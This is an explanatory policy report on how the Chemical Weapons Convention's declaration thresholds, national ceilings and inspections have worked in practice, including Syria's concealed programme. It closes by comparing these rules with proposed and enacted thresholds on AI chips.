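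Declarations are also useful without inspections. If a Schedule 2 site handles 6 tonnes, the OPCW knows where it is, what it makes and how much it could make, and will notice if it grows past 10 tonnes. Members can also ask the OPCW for the list, which could help a government decide whether to demand a challenge inspection.

The lower threshold also makes it harder to avoid declaration with a small lie. Suppose both thresholds for a part B chemical were 10 tonnes. A company that handled 11 tonnes could claim to handle 9 and declare nothing. Under the actual rules, it would still have to declare the 9 tonnes, and the OPCW could compare that figure with reports from other sites and countries. To avoid declaring anything, the company would have to hide at least 10 of its 11 tonnes. The protection is modest, since nobody would visit the site to check the reported figure.

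Most Schedule 3 sites above the inspection threshold can expect few visits. The OPCW selects sites at random, weighing geography and what it knows about each site. The combined number of inspections a country can receive each year under the Schedule 3 and unscheduled rules is limited to three plus 5 per cent of the sites it declares under those rules, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can receive eight inspections a year, and one with 340 reaches the maximum. Sites too small to inspect still count toward the 5 per cent, so declaring more small sites slightly raises the number of inspections a country's large sites can receive.

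### Plant or plant site?

If a company makes the same chemical in several buildings, the need for a declaration can depend on whether those buildings count as separate plants. The Convention defines a plant as a relatively self-contained area, structure or building with one or more production units. A plant site is one or more plants in the same place under one operational control, including shared facilities such as offices, warehouses and laboratories.

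For Schedule 3 chemicals, a state must declare "plant sites that comprise one or more plants which produced" more than 30 tonnes in a year. This could mean either that at least one plant must pass 30 tonnes by itself or that the plants' combined output can pass it.

The UK government adds plants' output together before comparing it with the threshold. Its guide for companies, *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 chemicals* (2025), gives the example of three plants on one site that expect to make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical. Each is below the 30-tonne threshold, but the total is 40 tonnes, so the company must declare and fill in a record for each plant. If the plants expect to make 10, 5 and 6 tonnes, the total is 21 tonnes and no declaration is due. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) uses the same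 method. In its example, plants made 50, 30 and 45 kilograms of a part A chemical, for a total of 125 kilograms, which is above the 100-kilogram threshold.

The treaty text fits the separate reading better. For Schedule 2 sites, it requires details of each plant that "falls under the specifications" of the threshold paragraph, which implies that plants meet the specifications individually. Elsewhere, the drafters used totals for the whole site. The 200-tonne rule for unscheduled chemicals applies to plant sites that produced that much, without mentioning individual plants, and the Schedule 3 inspection rule refers to sites that produced more than "200 tonnes aggregate". On the separate reading, the British example of 20, 5 and 15 tonnes would not be declarable under the treaty.

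The British guides are not entirely consistent either. The Schedule 2 guide describes a Schedule 3 plant as one that itself made more than 30 tonnes, which counts each plant separately, but its worked examples use the site total. The OPCW handbook repeats the treaty's phrase and notes that thresholds apply to "the plant, plant site or country as appropriate", which does not resolve the question.

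The British method is stricter, and a government that uses it does not breach the Convention. Any site with one plant above 30 tonnes also has a site total above 30 tonnes, so adding the plants together covers every site that the separate reading covers, as well as some others. It also removes an incentive to split production, since under the separate reading a company could avoid declaring 58 tonnes by making 29 in each of two buildings.

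The 200-tonne inspection threshold for Schedule 3 applies to a site's total on either reading, but only if the site is already declared. Suppose one building at a site makes 150 tonnes of phosgene and another makes 80. Each is above 30 tonnes, so the state declares the site, and the total of 230 tonnes makes it open to inspection. If ten buildings instead make 29 tonnes each, the site makes 290 tonnes, but on the separate reading no plant is declarable, so there is no declared site to inspect.

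The total for unscheduled organic chemicals has its own counting rules. If a plant makes a product in several steps, only the final product counts, plus any intermediates that another plant on the site uses. Polymers don't count, but the smaller molecules that a site makes to build them do. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt, but once a site synthesises anything else on the list, its hydrocarbons count too. A site whose refinery unit made only 195 tonnes of hydrocarbons would be exempt. If the site also made 10 tonnes of an alcohol, its total would be 205 tonnes and the state would have to declare it.

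### National totals and the 34 small plants

Besides declaring plant sites, each state reports aggregate national data, which are its yearly totals for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical. The totals cover production, imports and exports, plus processing and consumption for Schedule 2 chemicals. The state must break down its imports and exports by partner country, but it does not identify companies or individual shipments.

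States used different methods in their first declarations, and in 2002 the members agreed on common rules. A state leaves a Schedule 2 activity out of its totals if the whole country's amount for the year is no more than the declaration threshold for that chemical, so a few grams imported for research don't have to appear. Schedule 3 imports and exports follow the same principle, with a limit of 30 tonnes. When trade with one partner is below the threshold, the state reports it as less than that amount, so an export of 25 tonnes to one country appears as "<30 tonnes". Importing and exporting states often report different figures for the same trade.

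Each government decides how to collect its figures. According to the UK government's *Aggregate national data electronic declarations for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals* (2025), all UK producers, importers and exporters of these chemicals must report, "regardless of the volumes involved", and so must processors and consumers of Schedule 2 chemicals. This includes traders who never open the containers. Failing to return the form on time without a reasonable excuse is an offence. Companies must also name their British suppliers and customers, which helps officials find businesses that have never reported. Reporting does not in itself make a company subject to OPCW inspection.

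National totals can reveal output that no single plant has to declare. Suppose a country has 34 plants on 34 separate sites, and each makes 29 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride a year. Every plant is one tonne below the threshold, so the state declares none of them, and inspectors have no site to visit. Together they make 986 tonnes:

34 plants × 29 tonnes = 986 tonnes

The 34 plants' combined output of 986 tonnes is nearly 33 times the declaration threshold and almost five times the inspection threshold. A government that collects figures from every producer would report this total without declaring any plant that accounts for it, and the OPCW could ask why. Members have agreed to answer such requests within 90 days, at least to say what they are doing about them. But Part VIII does not oblige the state to name the plants, and inspectors could visit them only at the state's invitation or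 through a challenge inspection.

The result depends heavily on how the plants are arranged and how the government collects its data.

| Arrangement | Plant-site declaration | Routine inspection | National total reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 separate sites, government collects from all producers | None | No | 986 tonnes |
| 34 separate sites, government collects only from declared sites | None | No | None |
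| One site, plants counted separately, government collects from all producers | None | No | 986 tonnes |
| One site, plants added together as in the United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | 986 tonnes |

The second row is the weak point. A government that builds its total only from the sites it already declares will miss everything below the threshold, yet its total will look complete. The 2002 decision does not forbid this, since it governs how states report data and leaves them to decide how to collect it. Schedule 3 production also has less guidance than any other category. The OPCW handbook's summary table lists a national threshold of 30 tonnes for it, but according to a later note, the members have agreed no guidelines for it.

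A correct national total can also hide small plants. Suppose the 34 plants share their country with one large plant that makes 5,000 tonnes of the same chemical. The country's total is 5,986 tonnes, which the state reports as 5,990 because declarations use three significant figures. It declares the large plant's output only as a range, from 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. The large plant could have made all 5,990 tonnes, so no one could tell from these figures that the small ones exist.

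For Schedule 2 the check is much better, because sites report actual amounts. If a country reports 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol production and its declared sites add up to 38.5, small producers must have made about 1.5 tonnes between them, or somebody has made a mistake. The national figures also allow a rough check on stocks:

change in national stock = production + imports − exports − consumption

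A country that makes 400 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical, imports 100, exports 150 and consumes 320 should end the year with 30 tonnes more than it started with. An analyst could watch for a stock that grows every year without a clear commercial reason. This calculation can't be done for Schedule 3 chemicals, because countries don't report how much they consume. A country could make 10,000 tonnes of phosgene, and its reported totals would be the same whether its factories had used all of it or stored some.

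### Mixtures

Many products contain only a little of a scheduled chemical, and extracting it may be difficult or pointless. The treaty exempts mixtures with a "low concentration", unless the amount of the chemical and how easily it can be recovered pose a risk. It left the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, to set the numerical limit for a low concentration.

In May 2000, three years after the Convention entered into force, its members agreed that mixtures with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2 part B or Schedule 3 chemical need no declaration. They took until December 2009 to agree on the harder case of Schedule 2 part A chemicals, which include BZ. A mixture with 1 per cent or less of these is exempt. Between 1 and 10 per cent, a site must declare only if its yearly amount reaches the inspection threshold, which is 10 kilograms for BZ and a tonne for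 the others. Above 10 per cent, the ordinary declaration threshold applies.

PFIB is probably part of the reason for the nine-year gap. It forms in small concentrations in the waste of plants that make fluorinated plastics, and companies normally destroy it on site. A strict rule would have meant declaring factories because of their waste, while a loose one would have exempted large flows of a chemical poisonous enough to be listed in part A. The middle band from 1 to 10 per cent looks like a compromise between the two.

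In mixtures above the limit, only the weight of the scheduled chemical counts. A country that imports 100 tonnes of a mixture with 40 per cent triethanolamine reports 40 tonnes. The limit creates a sharp step at 30 per cent. A plant that makes 100 tonnes of a 31 per cent mixture must declare because it has made 31 tonnes of the chemical, while a plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of a 30 per cent mixture does not have to declare, although it has made 300 tonnes.

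The British guidance applies the limit to the concentration "at any point in the operation", so a plant that reaches 90 per cent still has to declare, even if the company dilutes the chemical before anyone measures it. The guidance is also slightly stricter than the decision of 2000 because its limit starts at 30 per cent, a level the decision exempts.

Dilution makes the national stock calculation less reliable. When an ink maker produces ink containing 20 per cent thiodiglycol, the site reports the processing, but later sales of the ink are not recorded, so the accounts don't show whether the thiodiglycol has been sold in ink or is still in a warehouse.

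Since April 2000, members have not been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the Convention. Products with up to 10 per cent of a part B chemical are exempt, as are consumer goods packaged for individual use. So a drum of the 20 per cent ink could move around a member state without any declaration, but its maker could not lawfully ship it to a non-member.

### No national ceiling

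Parts VII, VIII and IX do not limit how much of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical a state may make, hold or trade, and have no equivalent of the one-tonne rule in Part VI. A country that doubles its phosgene output has to report the larger figure and accept inspections, but it does not need permission. The general purpose criterion still applies, though a country with a large plastics industry may be able to justify enormous quantities.

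The drafters' reporting ranges allow for a single Schedule 3 site reporting more than 100,000 tonnes a year. By a common estimate, about 37,000 tons of phosgene were made for all the armies of the First World War combined. A national ceiling low enough to matter militarily would therefore have closed such a site, because any ceiling that let it operate would also have let the country hold more phosgene than was made for the whole war.

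Industry had good reasons to refuse any ceiling between these levels. Companies would have needed a share of a national quota before they could expand, and governments would have had to divide the quota among competitors. The equal limit that works for Schedule 1 would have made no sense for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, because demand for plastics and pesticides rises with population and wealth. Unequal limits would have fixed each country's share of the world chemical market by treaty, and states with young industries would probably have refused to sign. Article XI of the Convention requires members to avoid hampering each other's economic and technological development, which is hard to reconcile with a cap on ordinary manufacturing.

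The argument is weaker for some of Schedule 2. Almost nobody needs large amounts of BZ or amiton, and a national ceiling of, say, 100 kilograms of BZ would have cost industry almost nothing. Because the treaty has no such ceiling, if a state declared 500 kilograms, inspectors would visit the site and ask what the drug was for, and other members would have to argue from the general purpose criterion that the amount was too large.

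## How well have the ceiling and the thresholds worked in practice?

At the end of 2024, 80 of the 193 States Parties had at least one laboratory or industrial site to declare. The OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 of these sites and gave the number that inspectors visited that year in each category.

| Category | Declared | Open to routine inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average years between visits at that pace |
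|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 25 |

The last column divides the number of sites open to inspection by the number of inspections. The inspection threshold makes the most difference for Schedule 2, where it exempts half the declared sites. It exempts only 26 of the 400 Schedule 3 sites, probably because a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a bulk chemical usually makes more than 200. The OPCW lowers a Schedule 3 site's chance of selection if inspectors have already visited to check other kinds of chemicals made there.

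Inspectors made 241 industry visits every year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic, then rose to 200 by 2024. According to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties*, the members agreed on a budget that would restore 241 inspections in 2027. A year later, missing American dues led the Director-General to plan a pause in operations.

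In the 200 inspections of 2024, inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", their most serious kind of finding. Eleven inspections left an issue that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the state supply more information in its declarations. Three times they arrived at a site that was not subject to inspection, because of a mistake in the declaration.

The paperwork at declared sites is often flawed, but inspectors found no sign in 2024 that anyone was using these sites to make weapons. That is weaker evidence of compliance than it sounds. The UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) says visits aim to verify the accuracy of the site's own declaration, and inspectors took samples in only six of the 200 visits. A weapons programme at an undeclared site would not have changed any of these figures.

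The one-tonne ceiling has caused even less trouble. No state is publicly known to have exceeded it with declared holdings. From 1997 to July 2023, all the states that had declared chemical weapons stockpiles together withdrew 2.913 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals from them for permitted purposes, which one state could lawfully have done in three years. The OPCW does not publish how much the states' small-scale facilities produce, but if that amount is similarly modest, the ceiling has never stopped a government from doing something it wanted to do openly.

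### When exporter and importer disagree

Suppose a company in one country ships 500 tonnes of triethanolamine to another country in 2023. By the end of March 2024, both governments send the OPCW their aggregate national data. The exporting government reports sending 500 tonnes to the other country, but the importing government reports receiving only 440. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, compares the two figures and asks both governments to explain the 60-tonne difference, which the OPCW calls a transfer discrepancy. The governments then check their customs records and company returns, and one of them may amend its declaration.

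The Convention's text does not specify how large a gap should prompt a question. The Secretariat has generally used the chemical's declaration threshold as the cutoff. For triethanolamine that is 30 tonnes, so if the importer in the example had reported 480 tonnes, nobody would have asked about the gap.

This 30-tonne margin is the closest the Convention comes to a tolerance for accounting error. Because it is a fixed weight instead of a percentage, it equals 0.3 per cent of the trade for a country that imports 10,000 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride from one supplier, and half of the trade for a country that imports 60 tonnes.

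Discrepancies are common in declared transfers of scheduled chemicals. According to the OPCW, governments declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members for 2023. Of the 807 above the declaration threshold, 567, or 70 per cent, showed a discrepancy. These discrepancies involved 89 States Parties, nearly half the membership. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* reports a similar rate for 2019, with 581 discrepancies in 817 transfers, or 71 per cent.

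The OPCW's report for 2024 does not include the number of discrepancies that governments resolved, only that the Secretariat was still following them up. However many they resolved, the steady rate of discrepancies suggests that settling old cases has done little to remove the causes of new ones.

The importing and exporting countries' figures can differ even when both governments report honestly. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) notes that the United Kingdom collects data with no minimum quantity. If ten British companies each buy 5 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical from the same country, the British figure includes all 50 tonnes, but an exporting government that asks only companies shipping more than 30 tonnes will report nothing. A cargo that leaves port on 28 December and arrives in mid-January falls into different years for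 the two countries, which can create a mismatch in both years. When goods pass through a third country, the exporter may name that country as the destination while the importer names the country where the chemical was made. Some companies also don't know that a solvent they buy under a brand name contains a scheduled chemical.

Schedule 1 trade has far fewer mismatches. For 2023, governments declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, and both sides reported 28 of them. Schedule 1 shipments require advance notice, so each government has a record before anything moves. Governments could hardly give such notice for Schedule 3 chemicals, of which members traded over half a million tonnes in 2023.

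Comparing trade figures can expose a government that lies about its imports, because it does not control what the exporting government reports. If it imports 200 tonnes of a precursor and declares 50, an honest exporter's figure will reveal the 150-tonne gap. But that discrepancy will be one of several hundred, nearly all with innocent causes, and the government can blame its customs office, as many honest governments do. There is no public case of a transfer discrepancy leading the OPCW to a hidden weapons programme.

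### Late, missing and forgotten declarations

In 2024, 102 States Parties sent their reports on the past year, and 76 of them met the 90-day deadline. A separate OPCW (2025) status report shows that 20 of the 26 late states had facilities or activities to declare, and the other six wrote that they had none. The remaining 91 members sent nothing. Most of them presumably have no chemical industry that crosses a threshold, but a missing report doesn't show whether a state has nothing to declare or has never checked. One member had still not filed the initial declaration that each state owes when it joins.

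Wealthy states with good administrations have missed deadlines as well. The United States owed its first industry declarations in 1997, but it first needed a law and then regulations to make companies report, so the declarations did not reach The Hague until 2000. The omission was obvious, because everyone knew that the United States had a large chemical industry and had not declared it.

Finding a single undeclared plant in a state that otherwise files on time is harder. An inspector might notice a supplier's name in the records of a declared site, or a discrepancy might lead a government to an importer that had never registered. In both cases the OPCW depends on the government to follow up, because routine inspectors cannot visit an undeclared plant.

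An honest state can also lose track of actual weapons. Albania, a member from the start, told the OPCW in 2003 that it had found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, most of it mustard gas, in old army bunkers. Its former communist government had acquired the stock, about 16 times the national ceiling, in the 1970s. The OPCW learned of it because Albania reported it, and Albania then destroyed the stock under inspection.

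Libya, by contrast, hid some of its weapons on purpose. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the convention in 2004, declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas and began to destroy it. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities reported a further stock that included several hundred shells filled with mustard gas. OPCW inspectors, who had by then been visiting Libya for seven years, confirmed it in January 2012.

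### Syria

Syria was not a member of the Convention in August 2013, when rockets carrying sarin struck Eastern Ghouta, a group of suburbs near Damascus. American intelligence put the death toll at more than 1,000, according to the Hindustan Times article *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. The Syrian government blamed rebels, but it agreed to join the Convention under Russian and American pressure, and this agreement averted American air strikes. The ceiling and the thresholds did not bind Syria until it joined, so they could not have exposed its programme before then.

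Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, mostly ingredients for nerve agents, and 26 chemical weapons sites. Ships carried the chemicals out of Syria in 2014, and other states and commercial plants destroyed them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of 27 production facilities.

The Secretariat set up a Declaration Assessment Team in 2014 to check whether Syria's declaration was complete. Its members interviewed Syrian officials, took samples and compared documents. Over the following decade they raised 26 issues and resolved seven. Syria amended its declaration 20 times, disclosing a production facility, four research and development facilities, activities involving six more warfare agents and a substantial number of munitions.

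Syria's corrections to its declaration tended to follow what investigators had already found, according to *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), an article on Al-Bab, a website about the Arab world. One dispute concerned an underground site at al-Nasiriyah, which Syria had declared as a former production facility. In July 2021, while questions about the site were open, Syria told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had hit it a month earlier.

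Samples provided some of the best evidence. In November 2018, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at the Barzah laboratories of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the institute at the centre of the weapons programme. The chemical belongs to a family that includes breakdown products of sarin and VX. Six years later, Syria had still not explained its presence to the OPCW's satisfaction. By May 2021, samples taken elsewhere had also revealed a chemical warfare agent, according to Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, ‘gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies’ remain* (2021), a United Nations news report.

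The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, had ordered these inspections of Barzah and a second site twice a year, with access to every room. Inspectors went to Barzah because of what they already suspected about the institute, not because of the thresholds. The amount they found was far below the one-tonne declaration threshold for a Schedule 2 precursor. The schedules did help, because chemists could use them to decide which substances to look for.

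Chemical attacks continued after Syria's declared chemicals had left the country. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) counts six between October 2016 and April 2018 that OPCW investigators have attributed to Assad's forces. Three took place around the town of Latamneh in March 2017, two of them with sarin, which Syria was no longer supposed to have. Other attacks used chlorine, a common water treatment chemical. Chlorine is in no schedule and does not count as an organic chemical, so a state could stockpile it without crossing any threshold in the Convention. Only the general purpose criterion can make it a chemical weapon.

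In July 2020, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the places where it had made and stored those used at Latamneh. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights, including its vote, which they had never done to any state before. Even then, the OPCW could show that Syria's declaration was incomplete but not where the remaining weapons were.

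After Assad fled to Russia in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in and opened its archives, and the scale of the omissions became clearer. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) compares the 26 declared locations with more than 100 others that may have played a part in the programme, though many of these may turn out to be irrelevant. By May 2026, OPCW teams had visited more than 20 locations and judged that at least four of them could be declarable.

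Some of what the inspectors saw was in poor condition. Buried barrels contained traces of two chemical warfare agents. In the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site that Syria had already reported to the Secretariat, and the army opened an investigation. The threat of violence forced inspectors to leave the country in March 2026. That month, the OPCW (2026) reported that it had started a complete new inventory of the programme's sites, equipment and munitions.

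They returned in the spring, and in May they found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several locations in central Syria and near the northern coast, together with chemicals and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type that struck Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, said that the find confirmed what his staff had concluded since 2014, and he described the former government's attempts to mislead the Secretariat as unsuccessful (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*). Inspectors never accepted the declaration, but the attempts partly succeeded, because Assad's forces hid the bombs from them for more than ten years.

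In June, the new government added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to the declaration, according to the foreign minister (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs found in May, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. In early November, they identified more equipment that they thought had probably served to make or use chemical weapons (SANA, the Syrian state news agency, *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*). Later that month, Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, SANA, 2026).

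Neither the national ceiling nor any plant threshold helped to expose these weapons. The evidence came from people at Ghouta and Latamneh, laboratory samples, interviews with Syrian experts and, eventually, a new government willing to hand over the files. A threshold can help to expose a company that crosses it openly, or one whose customers and suppliers report honestly. But Assad's government controlled the factories, the ledgers and the office that compiled the declarations. It had no reason to report a weapons plant, whatever the plant's size or the threshold.

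The one-tonne ceiling was also irrelevant. A bomb designed to spread a chemical agent is a chemical weapon under Article II even when it is empty, so the lawful number was zero, however much agent the 42 bombs could hold.

Syria's signed declaration also gave inspectors a specific account of its programme to test against samples and testimony, and each contradiction gave them grounds for another question. If Syria had not declared 26 locations and 1,300 tonnes, the OPCW would have had only allegations to pursue. The declaration also led to the removal of a very large stock from a country at war, which probably saved many lives even though Assad kept some weapons back.

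### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The Convention deals with suspected hidden sites through challenge inspections, which only a State Party can request. The request must name the site, describe the concern and give the information behind it. The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires the votes of three-quarters of its members, or 31 of the 41. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, and the accused state has no right to refuse it.

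Once the inspectors land, the accused state can negotiate the site's boundary and access inside it. The state may cover sensitive equipment or limit which rooms the team enters, but it must then make every reasonable effort to address the concern by other means. It must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. With the 12 hours' notice, that can leave up to five days for a clean-up, although the team can watch vehicles leaving the site for part of that time. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the two sides agree to extend it.

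No request for one has ever become public, and the OPCW recorded none in 2024. Its staff still train for them.

Some supporters of the Convention see this as a success, since a state that fears a surprise visit may decide not to cheat. Nobody can test that claim directly, because a government that decides not to build a weapon leaves little evidence. The threat of a visit was not enough to deter Libya and Syria, which both kept undeclared weapons while subject to it.

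Governments' fear that inspectors would find nothing explains the record better. The accused state would then announce that the OPCW had cleared it, and the accuser would have lost credibility and perhaps revealed a spy or a satellite's abilities. The Council may also consider whether a request was abusive and make the accuser pay part of the cost. To have a good chance of finding something, a government must know the exact building, and the weapons must still be there five days later. Syria may have used more than 100 undeclared locations. Choosing the right one would have required very good intelligence, and a government with intelligence that good might have preferred to keep watching instead of requesting an inspection.

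Governments have also had less confrontational options, such as asking each other for clarification, directly or through the Council. After Syria joined, a special Council decision in September 2013 let inspectors visit any site that a member linked to the programme, which gave them much of what a challenge inspection would have offered. The United Kingdom, which accuses Russian operatives of using a Novichok agent in England in 2018, asked the OPCW to analyse samples from the attack but did not demand access to a Russian laboratory. In 2024, Ukraine likewise invited OPCW experts to examine evidence from the front line, and two laboratories found the riot control agent CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench.

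These methods can establish that somebody used a chemical, and sometimes who did. They cannot get inspectors into a building in a country that refuses entry, which is the purpose of a challenge inspection. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero also called on Sudan in November 2026 to investigate allegations of chemical attacks there and share the results, a request that depended on Sudan's cooperation. No government has requested a challenge inspection in nearly thirty years, so the first request would look like an exceptionally grave accusation. That gives every government another reason to leave it to others.

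## What ceilings and thresholds have been proposed or used for AI chips?

No international treaty limits AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains one of the most detailed drafts of such a treaty, with a commentary on each article. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that campaigns against building AI far more capable than people. The other numbers below come from United States export controls, which restrict what companies may sell abroad.

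| Rule | Number, in H100-equivalents | Applies to | Use of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement, 2025 | 16 | One site or linked group of chips | Declaration and inspection threshold |
| US Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | About 50,000 up to the end of 2027 | Each of most countries | National ceiling on imports |
| Small orders under the same rule | About 1,700 a year | One buyer | Exemption from licences and from the ceiling |
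| US rule, January 2026 | Half of US sales of the same chip model | China and Macau together | National ceiling on imports |
| US rule, November 2026 | About 758 | One data centre, or several linked ones | Licence threshold |

A company needs the government's permission to go above a licence threshold, so crossing one has heavier consequences than crossing a declaration threshold. None of the five numbers is a tolerance.

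The American ceilings also bind a different party from the Convention's one-tonne limit. A State Party that holds two tonnes of sarin has broken its own commitment under the treaty. If a country obtains more chips than the United States allows, it has broken no commitment, since it never agreed to the ceiling, and only the seller or smuggler has broken American law.

### The 16-chip threshold

Scher and colleagues want governments to halt work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until somebody can build it safely. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

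The proposed agreement enforces these limits through checks on chips. Each government must make sure that any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory is in a facility it has declared to the agreement's technical body, where inspectors can verify what the chips are doing. Sixteen H100-equivalents cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A group of chips exceeds the threshold if either its computing capacity or its memory is greater than that of 16 H100s. The capacity limit is 15,824 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes. Groups of chips often reach the memory limit first. NVIDIA's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s exceed the limit. A company could therefore keep one standard server of eight H200s outside a declared facility, but not two. Seventeen of the older A100s with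 80 gigabytes each also exceed the memory limit, although their combined speed equals that of only about five H100s. The memory limit is intended to make it harder to spread a banned training run over many small sites.

Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if somebody has networked them to work on the same task. The authors chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. One of their examples of a group over the limit is three eight-chip H100 servers in one building.

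This test does not depend on who owns the chips. Two companies that each keep ten H100s in the same rented server hall would together have a group of 20, though neither owns more than 16. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, defines a plant site partly by who operates it.

Some of the wording needs work, which the authors expect, since they call their numbers best guesses. The definition covers "any set of AI chips" above the limit, which read literally could include 20 chips scattered over 20 cities, but the authors explain in the commentary that they mean chips in one place or linked together. The definition also covers groups above 16 H100-equivalents, while the article on unmonitored chips exempts groups below 16, so neither provision settles the status of a group of exactly 16. Two full servers would make such a group, because manufacturers commonly sell H100s in servers of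 eight.

The 16-chip threshold triggers both declaration and inspection, as the 200-tonne threshold does for unscheduled organic chemicals. The inspections would be far more intrusive than a visit every few decades. Inspectors could be present continuously, install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it matches. The owner keeps the chips and may still use them for permitted work. The government may have to move a small group of chips into a larger data centre, and the owner would then use them remotely.

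Each government must file a register of its covered groups within 120 days after the agreement takes effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists each group's location, the type and number of its chips, the connections between them, and any serial numbers. The OPCW, by comparison, collects declarations of past activity once a year.

Two further rules address bookkeeping gaps like those in chemical declarations. Governments must announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working chips until officials certify their destruction, so a government could not explain a shortfall by claiming that the missing chips had failed and been scrapped.

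### Why 16, and why some want more

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for a limit of 16. An illegal training run on 16 chips would take about two years to reach the banned level. Very few individuals own that many, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. They think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

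By that account, 16 is well within the range that outsiders would struggle to detect. Enforcing the threshold therefore depends on each government searching its own territory, using sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with data centre technicians and rewards for informants. This can work against companies and private owners, but it is much weaker when the government itself is hiding the chips. For that case, the proposal relies on foreign intelligence agencies and challenge inspections.

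They also consider a staged version. Governments would declare every data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and progressively smaller ones as inspectors gained experience. However, this would give a state more time to hide its smaller sites.

One critic, commenting online, thought the proposed limit of 16 chips was too low. The largest training runs then used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s nearly 2,000 years. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the critic argued that a limit would be safe enough if it made them take about 50 years. After allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, the critic arrived at a limit of about 64 chips.

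The disagreement is mostly about how much training is dangerous, because the draft bans runs 500 times smaller than the ones the critic had in mind. The chip limit follows from the training limit:

number of chips = training limit ÷ (speed of one chip × share of peak speed achieved × time to keep the run out of reach)

Applying the critic's 50 years and tenfold improvement to the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP gives about an eighth of one H100, which no government could enforce. Scher and colleagues accept a margin of two years and rely on a ban on research into better training methods to keep it from shrinking. Without the ban, two or three years of ordinary progress in algorithms could cut the margin to a few months.

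The authors suggest that the limit may have to fall to eight. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days. Keeping the change after that would require the agreement of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. By contrast, the Convention's one-tonne figure has not changed since the 1980s.

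### Splitting, and the missing national limit

A government or company could try to escape the threshold by dividing a large group of chips into small ones. The draft prohibits breaking up or reassigning an existing group to bring it below the threshold. It also prohibits linking small groups into a covered one, rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring, or using them for banned training. The Convention's rules for industry are more lenient. On the reading that counts each plant separately, a company may divide its production between buildings to stay below the threshold.

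The ban on splitting covers only chips that were once together or that somebody later connects. A government that bought its chips in lots of 15 from the start and stored each lot in a different town would be in breach only once it networked or rotated the chips or used them for a banned run, and inspectors would not be visiting any of the towns.

Article V, which sets the rules for unmonitored chips, puts no limit on how many small groups one country may contain, so ten thousand groups of 15 would be lawful. Much like the Convention's rules for Schedule 3 chemicals, the draft sets a threshold for each site but no national ceiling on what falls below it. It also has no equivalent of the Convention's aggregate national data, because the register covers only groups above the threshold.

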